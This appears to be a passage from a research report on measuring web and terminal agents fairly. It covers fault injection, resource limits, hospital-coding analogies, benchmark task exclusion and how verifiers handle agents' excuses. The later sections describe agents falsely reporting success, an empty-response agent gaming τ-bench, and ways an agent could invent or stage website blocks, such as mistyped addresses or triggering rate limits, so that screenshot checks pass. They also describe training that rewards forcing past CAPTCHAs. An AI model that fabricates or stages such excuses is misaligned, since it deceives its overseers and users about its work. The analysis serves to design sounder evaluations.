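Evaluators can avoid refusals and outages by using copies of websites. Kar and colleagues built two kinds of copy to train their agent. For one kind, software recorded all the traffic between a browser and a real site, then replayed it with the network disconnected. The main difficulty was that some details in a browser's requests, such as timestamps and session tokens, change on every visit, so new requests don't match the recorded ones. An automated process compared visits to find these details and wrote rules for ignoring them. Kar and colleagues kept 15,600 recorded environments, each with a task that an agent had completed on the recording.

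Recordings handle some functions poorly, such as a shopping cart that has to remember its contents. For these, Kar and colleagues had a coding agent write 2,810 small websites from scratch, modelled on the functions of real ones. They used 2,560 of the sites, with 44,227 tasks, for training and kept 250 sites with 500 tasks for testing.

An agent tested next year will meet the same copies as one tested today, and no site owner can block it. But a copy shows only how well an agent works when nothing blocks it. Copies also leave out some sites and tasks, because recording works only on sites that behave predictably, and keeping only tasks that an agent completed excludes the hardest ones. Kar and colleagues' agent solved 70.6% of the test tasks on written sites and 39.2% of those in Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. The tasks differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of blocks. Training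 raised success over the original model by 13.7 points on the written sites and 10.6 on the live ones, which suggests that improvement on copies at least partly carries over to live sites.

Locally run tests can be faulty too. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming and system tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, does not depend on live websites as WebVoyager does. Terminal-Bench's maintainers (2026) still changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. Pass rates rose most on tasks that had failed because of outdated components, unsuitable computing resources or badly specified instructions. Some tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable.

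### Deliberate faults

An evaluator who controls the connection can also add faults and compare the results with fault-free runs. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy, a program that relays and can alter network traffic, between agents and websites. The proxy replaced some pages with errors without changing the agent or the benchmark.

They used it on three benchmarks: WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum; REAL, which has replicas of popular sites such as Amazon; and WebVoyager, which uses live sites. Each benchmark had its own agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simulated network error was a ten-second delay followed by an error page, and the simulated server error was the common code 500. Kara and colleagues expected a competent agent to refresh the page, as a person would, and in some runs they instructed it to. The table gives the percentage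 of tasks that succeeded.

| Condition | WebArena (660 tasks) | REAL (112 tasks) | WebVoyager (643 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without faults | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

The proxy alone did not reduce success, so the faults caused the drops. On WebArena, agents that met a network error took about 3 steps per task instead of 13, often because they immediately declared the task impossible. WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors because its software sent it to Google whenever a page failed.

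The runs with the extra instruction directly test whether the failures were controllable. On WebVoyager, one piece of advice recovered almost all the success lost to network errors, so nearly all of those failures were avoidable, and a verifier would have been wrong to excuse them as platform faults. On WebArena, the advice recovered about 40% of the loss from network errors, and on REAL it recovered none. The failures that remained may have been unavoidable, or the agent may have followed the advice badly. The WebVoyager gain from advice after server errors is uncertain because Kara and colleagues give it as 0.25% in their text but 11 points in their table.

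These runs also let graders estimate q, the share of blocked runs that would have succeeded without the block, instead of assuming it. For WebVoyager's agent and these injected faults, q is about 0.42, the rate at which the agent completed the same tasks without faults. Giving full credit for a blocked run assumes that q is 1. Real blocks may fall on harder or easier tasks, so their q could differ.

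GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may refresh a failed page without being told to. Training can also help. In the version of the paper published a year later, Kara and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on runs that recovered from injected faults, which raised its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%.

Injecting the same fault for every agent does not make its effect the same. When Kara and colleagues delayed the scripts that make a page work, agents using the browser-control program Playwright did notably worse once the delay passed five seconds, while agents using another program, Selenium, declined only after thirty. If each language model had used a different program, a grader comparing the models would have misjudged them.

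The evaluator also chooses how often faults occur, so the results do not measure how much real faults lower scores. A network error that lowers the WebVoyager agent's score by 40 points when it occurs in every task would lower it by about 4 points if it occurred in one task in ten. The evaluator has to measure the real frequency on live websites. A proxy that follows a fixed schedule does not react to rapid requests, so it cannot reproduce the blocks that agents cause by sending them.

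*AgentHeal* (2026) tests how agents handle barriers that refreshing the page does not clear, such as login walls, paywalls, CAPTCHAs, regional restrictions and removed pages. The agent has to recognise the barrier, leave the blocked path and find another source that serves the user's original goal. The benchmark then checks whether that source is acceptable. *AgentHeal* also describes an earlier benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, which adds faults only if the task remains solvable, so a failure cannot be excused because the task had become impossible.

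### Limits on computing resources

Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to remove the barriers they found and let each agent continue. Anthropic did something similar for one kind of barrier, the shortage of memory and processing power. It ran the same Claude model, with the same software and tasks, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, errors caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

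The success rate did not rise steadily. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% but left the success rate within its normal variation. Anthropic concludes that most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, and reports seeing this in the runs. The scores alone are weaker evidence, because if half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, the success rate would have risen by only about 1.9 points, and the scores varied by nearly that much across the moderate settings.

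Beyond three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided a crash had succeeded, fewer crashes could not explain the whole rise. The extra memory also let agents use methods that had been impossible. On one statistical task, some models first installed large software libraries and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory. A memory limit is therefore partly an outside condition and partly a test of whether an agent can work within it.

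On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences between agents of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless their set-ups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

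### Ambulances as a natural experiment

Ambulance dispatch sometimes comes close to assigning patients to hospitals at random, which nobody does deliberately to test a rating. Doyle, Graves and Gruber used it in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* to test whether American hospitals with better Medicare scores give better care. In many places, several ambulance companies serve the same streets. Dispatchers may rotate calls between them or send the nearest vehicle, and a neighbouring company steps in when the local one is busy. The companies also favour different hospitals. In a New York study that Doyle and colleagues cite, fire department ambulances took 64% of patients who lived near a public hospital to that hospital, while private non-profit ambulances took 29%.

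The ambulance company that answers a call affects where a patient goes but should be unrelated to how ill the patient is. For each patient, Doyle and colleagues calculated the average score of the hospitals where the same company took its other patients. They compared patients from the same postal code who were picked up by different companies. Their data covered 546,700 Medicare emergencies between 2008 and 2012, involving 29 conditions, such as stroke and hip fracture, that leave people little choice about going to hospital. Patients' ages and most of their illnesses were nearly the same whichever hospitals the company favoured. The distance travelled differed by up to a mile, compared with an average of seven miles.

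Hospitals' past death rates predicted whether these patients died. Going to a hospital with a high risk-adjusted death rate instead of a low one (a gap of two standard deviations, or 2.6 points) raised a patient's risk of dying within 30 days by 2.1 points, from an average of 17%. A conventional comparison gave only 1.1 points. That estimate may be lower because better hospitals attract patients who are sicker in ways the records miss, which would make differences in care look smaller than they are. But the 2.1 figure has a standard error of 0.8, so chance could explain the discrepancy.

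Medicare's process scores, which record, for example, how often heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival, also did well. Going to a hospital that scored 10 points higher lowered the risk of death within a year by 3.8 percentage points, from an average of 37.2%.

These results support risk adjustment much more strongly than the reviews of patients' notes, in which Hogan and colleagues found almost no link between mortality ratios and preventable deaths. The studies cover different countries and patients, but the definition of a preventable death may also help explain why their results differ. A difference of 2.1 points is about an eighth of the average death rate. If the benefit of a better hospital were spread evenly, each patient who died would have had roughly a 12% chance of surviving there, far below the 50% that Hogan and colleagues required to count a death as preventable.

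Ambulance patients are not typical, however, so the study is weaker evidence about planned treatment. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) tested scores using hospital closures instead, with Medicare claims for more than 30 million patients. If scores reflect care, deaths in an area should fall by a predictable amount when a poorly rated hospital closes and its patients go elsewhere. Risk-adjusted scores overstated real differences in mortality by about 7% or less, while unadjusted scores overstated them by 40%. Adjustment therefore removed most of the bias for mortality. For costs and length of stay, even adjusted scores overstated differences by about 40%. Patients still chose where to go after a closure, so they were not assigned at random.

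Hospital admissions in Upper Austria come even closer to random assignment. Schober's *Evaluating Hospital Performance* reports that hospitals there take turns, with one or two mainly responsible for admissions each day, so where an acute patient goes depends largely on the date.

An experiment can improve a rating as well as test it. Ambulance data give a less biased but noisier estimate of a hospital's quality, because few patients at any one hospital are there by chance. Risk adjustment gives a more precise estimate that may be biased. *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data* (Hull, 2018) combines the two. When Hull simulated Medicare payments based on the combined estimates, mostly the same types of hospital gained as before, but they gained more. He also found that patients tend to go to hospitals that suit them, so a single ranking is of limited use for advising an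 individual patient.

A benchmark could combine its data in the same way, using a few hundred runs paired with a reference agent to correct the scores from many thousands of ordinary runs. Its designers could choose at random which tasks to pair, so they would not have to wait for natural experiments such as those created by ambulance assignments or hospital closures.

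## Excuses the rated party can produce

Most runs will have no reference agent, so a grader has to rely on records that the agent and its developer help to produce. The fifth premise requires that the rated party cannot write the record of conditions. Hospitals don't meet this requirement because their own staff enter the diagnoses that determine how many deaths or readmissions Medicare expects.

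### More diagnoses after the readmission penalties

Congress created Medicare's readmission penalties in March 2010, and Medicare first applied them in October 2012, for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell, mostly between those two dates. *Hospital readmission reduction*, from the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, describes research by Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues that attributed 63% of the fall to how hospitals coded diagnoses.

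Hospitals can lower their adjusted readmission rates by recording more illnesses per patient, without helping any patient. Suppose 20% of patients return within 30 days, exactly as the model expects. If the added diagnoses raise the expected rate to 21%, the ratio of actual to expected readmissions falls from 1.00 to 0.95, although 20% of patients still return.

Much of this apparent gaming came from a change Medicare made to its electronic claim format at about the same time, which Ody, Msall and colleagues describe in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*. The old format had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and the new one had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, when Medicare encouraged hospitals to switch, 70% listed eleven or more.

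To remove the effect of the new format, Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The table gives the yearly change in the risk-adjusted readmission rate, in percentage points.

| Period | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010 to September 2012 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| October 2012 to November 2014 | −0.44 | −0.56 |

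After the law passed, the decline in readmissions sped up by 1.04 points a year with all diagnoses counted, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, with only nine. The smaller figure still adds up to 1.35 points over the thirty months before the penalties began. The penalties may not have caused that drop, because readmissions fell about as much, in proportion to their starting levels, for other conditions and at hospitals exempt from the penalties. Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

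Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, counted the kinds of illness recorded in nearly 48 million hospital stays. When a format change gave hospitals room to record more illnesses, the count rose by 17.7% for the penalised conditions and 17.9% for all others. If hospitals had used the extra room mainly to escape penalties, the count should have risen more for the penalised conditions.

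The effects of a second policy fit the gaming explanation better. From 2011, hospitals could earn payments for adopting electronic health records. After a hospital qualified, the number of illnesses recorded per stay rose by 0.195 for penalised conditions and fell by 0.016 for the rest. Hospitals may have used their new systems to document illness more fully where it paid to do so. But another measure of severity, the weight Medicare uses to set payments, moved in the opposite direction.

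The added diagnoses also contained real information. Adding patients' illnesses to a model of readmission improved its score on the usual discrimination test by 3.8 points out of 100 before the format changed and by 4.7 points afterwards, so at least some of the new entries described illnesses that the old format had left out.

### How much of the coding is false

Payment rules give hospitals another reason to record severe illness. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* examined the 20 groups of American admissions that brought in the most money. Between 2012 and 2016, in most of these groups, a growing share of admissions fell into the category for patients with a major complication or another serious illness, which added at least $1.2 billion to payments. The shift was most notable for heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are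 all covered by the readmission penalties. Yet patients' other illnesses did not increase consistently, and risk-adjusted death rates mostly held steady or improved. The study does not establish the cause, since hospitals were also adopting electronic records in those years.

False coding should leave a statistical trace. Suppose three patients without complications have death risks of 2%, 4% and 6%, and three with complications have risks of 10%, 12% and 14%. If the hospital wrongly codes the 6% patient as having complications, the average risk falls from 4% to 3% in the uncomplicated group and from 12% to 10.5% in the complicated group, so both groups look healthier although no patient's condition has changed.

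*Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* found traces of this kind in patients' ages, readmissions and deaths. But after controlling for other patient characteristics, it found a very small link between higher prices and complicated codes, and the link disappeared in the last five years of data. The study suggests that hospitals may already have exploited much of the opportunity. For MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, a key question is how much of the continued fall in readmissions after 2014 came from coding.

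The American evidence shows that the record can change sharply without any dishonesty. If every hospital adds diagnoses equally, comparisons between hospitals barely change, because Medicare estimates the weights from all hospitals. But Sukul and colleagues found that larger hospitals added more, which would make their patients look sicker than those of small hospitals.

Medicare's twelve-month rule did not stop the new format from inflating patients' expected risk. The rule excludes many diagnoses that first appear during the stay in question, so a hospital that wanted to inflate a patient's expected risk would have to do so in claims for earlier care. But the new format lengthened those earlier claims too.

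An agent's record could change in the same innocent way. Tang and colleagues counted blocks from the agent's recorded reasoning, so an update that made the agent describe obstacles in more detail would increase the count even if websites behaved as before.

### Choosing which patients count

Hospitals and doctors can also affect a score by changing which patients it covers. British general practices, for example, have earned payments for meeting treatment targets and could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and controls it in 70. If the practice excludes 10 of the other 30, its success rate rises from 70% to 78%. Some of the 10 may be unable to tolerate the drugs, but others may only have been hard to treat, and the success rate is the same either way.

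A palliative-care code instead raises the number of expected deaths. The Dr Foster Unit's mortality ratio for English hospitals adjusts for palliative care, since patients who receive it are likely to die. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death is 10% without the code and 50% with it. A hospital with 100 deaths against 100 expected could add the code for 20 more patients, which would raise its expected deaths to 108 and lower its ratio from 1.00 to 0.93. The code may be accurate for all 20, even if some need palliative care only because their hospital treatment failed.

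Surgeons can refuse patients altogether. Risk adjustment removes the motive to refuse a dangerous case when the model accounts for the danger, because the patient also raises expected deaths, but not when the surgeon sees a danger that the model omits. Suppose a surgeon's ordinary patients account for 10 deaths against 10 expected, and ten frail patients also need the operation. The model estimates each frail patient's risk of death at 10%, but the surgeon correctly estimates it at 30%. Operating on all ten would add 3 deaths but only 1 expected death, raising the surgeon's SMR from 1.00 to 1.18. Refusing them keeps the SMR at 1.00, and the score doesn't reflect the refusals because the model includes only patients who had the operation.

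### Tasks that developers leave out

A developer who removes tasks from a benchmark has the same power as a practice that excludes patients. The developers of the web agent Browser Use dropped 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks as "impossible" and reported 89% success on the remaining 588. Akkil and colleagues, who had two people check every task in the benchmark, found that many of the 55 were merely difficult.

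The exclusion could have raised the agent's score by several points. A score of 89% on 588 tasks means about 523 successes. If the agent had failed all 55 excluded tasks, its score on the full benchmark would have been 81.4%. If it had completed half of them, the score would have been 85.6%. Neither figure is a proper correction, because some of the excluded tasks had probably become impossible, but the differences are large enough to change how competing agents rank.

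Developers can also make tasks easier by rewording them. Skyvern dropped only 8 tasks but reworded many others. One original task asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe, and Skyvern's version accepted 4.5 stars, so the agent doesn't have to search through many pages of results. The published scores for Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator also leave out tasks, but Akkil and colleagues could not establish how many.

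Browser Use's grading also favoured high scores. An automatic evaluator labelled each run, and people then reviewed the runs it had marked as failures or uncertain, but not those it had marked as successes. Suppose 70 of 100 runs succeed and the evaluator mislabels 10% of runs in each direction. It passes 63 of the successes and 3 of the failures. Reviewing only the runs marked as failures restores the 7 missing successes but leaves the 3 false ones, so the score is 73% instead of 70%.

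Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing a task from the benchmark when it becomes impossible and recalculating every earlier score. Developers then could not gain by choosing which tasks to exclude. This requires someone to maintain the benchmark, and WebVoyager's creators have not been doing so.

### What agents report about their own runs

An agent's own account of a run can be badly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 never detected the privacy banner in BrowserArena's 80 BBC tasks, yet it marked 43 of them as complete. OpenAI's o4-mini had the next-highest count, at 19. Anupam and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as consistently misleading users about closing the banners.

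"Misleading" suggests more than the experiment can show, because the model received no screenshots and may not have known the banners were there. It also claimed success without mentioning an obstacle, which is the opposite of a false excuse, so the result is not evidence that agents invent blocks to avoid blame.

Agents often make false claims. On Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier found about 0.9 invented or contradicted claims per run for Fara-7B and 0.4 for GPT-5. These figures combine invented prices, false reports of completed actions, and claims that something does not exist, so they don't measure how often an agent falsely reports a block. One example of such a report is the false claim about a missing booking system that Rosset and colleagues use to explain their rules.

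### The agent that does nothing

An agent does not have to invent anything if the benchmark rewards inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of the benchmark's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, but the benchmark also counted an empty response as a success. The agent that did nothing scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

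A working agent can score less than an idle one because it risks doing something wrong on the impossible tasks. If a share u of tasks rewards inaction, the idle agent scores u. An agent that completes a share s of the other tasks, and correctly leaves things alone in a share r of the impossible ones, scores

(1 − u) × s + u × r

With u at 0.38, an agent that completes 30% of the possible tasks and correctly refuses 45% of the impossible ones scores about 36%, which is lower than the 38% an agent would get by refusing every task.

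Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, where success on a task does not match the skill the task is meant to test. They found such problems in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed. One remedy would be to pair each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one, such as changing a refundable ticket, and give credit only for getting both right. An agent that did nothing would then score zero, as would one that reported a block every time.

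### When a false report pays

Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever earns a reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes a task or if the verifier accepts its report that it was blocked, and 0 otherwise. When nothing is actually blocking the agent, an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts a false report with probability q. These probabilities are also the average rewards, so training favours the false report whenever q is greater than p.

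This incentive remains even when the average success rate is well above q, because p varies between tasks. An agent that succeeds on 65% of a benchmark may have a 90% chance on the easiest tasks and a 5% chance on the hardest. If q is 10%, the agent benefits from false reports on the hardest tasks. A developer may not notice, since everyone expects frequent failure on those tasks.

The agent can also make an honest attempt first and invent a block only if it fails. If the verifier is equally likely to accept the excuse at that point, this earns

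p + (1 − p) × q

which is greater than p whenever q is above zero. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, it earns 0.64. So q has to exceed p before it pays to skip the work, but any chance of being believed makes it pay to lie about work that failed.

The nearest published figure for q is the share of poor runs to which the Universal Verifier gives a passing process score, although this covers all mistakes, not just false reports. That share was 4% or 23%, depending on who labelled the runs. Fara-7B's process success rate on Online-Mind2Web was 25.8%. If false reports passed 23% of the time, they would score better than honest attempts on many of that agent's harder tasks, but at 4% they would do so only on tasks it almost never completes.

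Even these figures may be too low for an agent in training, because they come from runs of an agent that was not learning to satisfy this verifier. An agent that trains against a verifier for long enough may discover which excuses the verifier accepts, and q would then rise.

Penalising rejected reports would help. If an accepted report is worth 1 and a rejected one is penalised by c, an excuse after a failed attempt scores q − (1 − q) × c on average, where q is the chance that it is accepted. This is negative when c is greater than q / (1 − q), which is 0.11 for a q of 10% and 0.30 for a q of 23%. Honest agents would sometimes be penalised too. If the verifier accepts 85% of true reports, an honest report scores 0.85 − 0.15c on average, which stays positive until c reaches about 5.7. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore discourage false reports while keeping honest ones worthwhile.

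A developer can measure q directly on copies of websites, where the evaluator controls every page. If the evaluator has added no faults and the server's log shows that every page loaded, any report of an outage or a CAPTCHA is false. The share of these false reports that the verifier accepts is q.

### How well the defences work

The Universal Verifier guards against false excuses by giving screenshots precedence, using a rubric written in advance and labeling the outcome separately.

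Screenshots are effective against invented excuses, such as a CAPTCHA that never appeared, but less so when the agent stages the failure. An agent can open a mistyped address and capture the error page, or send requests so quickly that the site blocks it. The screenshot is genuine even though the excuse is false. Only evidence beyond the screenshot, such as a log of requests or another visitor's attempt, would show that the agent caused the failure.

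A narrow search can produce a similar excuse. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the Western Conference but checked only one of its two divisions. The verifier fails this agent because the other division is commonly known to exist. But a small clinic's booking page is not common knowledge, so if the agent never opens the right page, no screenshot contradicts its claim that online booking is unavailable. Looking at fewer pages therefore makes the excuse less likely to be caught.

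Adding images doesn't always make a judge more accurate either. Anupam and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two agents on 25 tasks. Its choices matched people's 79% of the time when it read only the agents' written records, 68% when it also saw animations of the runs, and 48% when it saw only the animations. The sample is small, and people's preferences may have depended on what the agents wrote. Still, a rule to trust images over words only helps if the judge can interpret the images well.

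A rubric written in advance still allows excuses, because the verifier decides only after the run whether a conditional criterion applies, using screenshots the agent chose to produce. The agent in the AirAsia task described earlier found flights and failed with a process score of 0.77. Suppose another agent searches the wrong dates, finds no flights and reports that none exist. If the verifier doesn't notice the wrong dates, it drops the criterion for the seat price and gives the agent 9/9. If it notices and deducts one of the search's two points, but grades the next step on the information the agent had, the score is 8/9, or 0.89, which still passes.

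The separate outcome label is the strongest of the three defences. An agent that reports a block has not given users what they asked for, so a false report gets no outcome credit, except on tasks like the AirAsia one, where the user accepts a report that something is unavailable. On the in-house runs, the verifier passed only 1% of outcome failures, while the verifiers supplied with WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web passed 45% and 22%. Much of that difference comes from the first verifier's newer language model. When Rosset and colleagues ran the two older verifiers on the same model, GPT-5.2, those rates fell to 10% and 7%, but both verifiers also rejected many more real successes.

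However, the outcome label also fails every agent that a site really did block. A developer can keep some of the process score and still reduce the incentive to lie, for instance by averaging the two. An accepted false report would then score half as much as a completed task, and skipping the work would give a higher expected score than attempting it only when q is more than twice p.

### Dropping blocked runs from training

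Kar and colleagues discard runs that their judge labels as website failures, so a false excuse earns the agent no reward but can spare it a penalty. Their training software has the agent attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose two of four attempts succeed. The average is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. If one failure is discarded because the judge blames the website, the average of the other three is 0.67. Each success then counts as +0.33 and the remaining failure as −0.67, while the discarded run counts for nothing.

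The software discourages every way of failing except the excused one, so the excused one becomes relatively more likely, even though the software does not directly reinforce what the agent did in the discarded run. The incentive is similar to a reward for reporting a block, but weaker.

An agent could also produce some of the signs that the judge looks for. The judge's instructions list repeated attempts at the same reasonable action, and several "wait" actions without progress, as signs of a website failure. An agent that is stuck because of its own errors may do both. Kar and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people 88% of the time, but that figure covers its verdicts in general and doesn't measure how often it wrongly attributes a failure to the website.

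Dropping runs also biases the training data, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the software collects 100 shopping runs and 100 information searches, then drops 30 shopping runs and 5 searches because websites blocked the agent. Shopping now makes up 42% of the remaining runs instead of half, so the agent gets less practice at the tasks websites are most likely to block.

The rule that the agent must have been on a reasonable path adds its own bias. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 48 of the 80 that meet no block, or 60%. Of the 20 blocked runs, it was doing well in 12 and had already made a serious mistake in 8. The judge discards the 12 and marks the 8 as incorrect, which leaves 48 successes in 88 runs, or 54.5%. A benchmark that used this rule for scoring would underrate the agent, because it would discard only the blocked runs that were going well.

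The most worrying bias is in what the agent learns to do when a website blocks it. If it gets past a CAPTCHA and finishes the task, the judge can mark the run correct, and the software reinforces what the agent did. If it tries and fails, the judge can discard the run. The agent can therefore get a reward for forcing its way past a block and no penalty for failing, but it never gets a reward for stopping and reporting the block honestly. Kar and colleagues trained on local copies of websites, where real refusals cannot occur, so the effect on their agent was probably small. It could be much larger for an agent that trains on live websites.

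A developer can partly correct the mix of tasks by giving the surviving runs more weight. In the example above, each remaining shopping run would count 1.43 times (100/70) and each remaining search run 1.05 times (100/95). But this works only if the surviving runs resemble the discarded ones. If the blocks appear mainly at checkout, few surviving runs show what the agent should do there, and giving the others more weight doesn't replace the missing practice.
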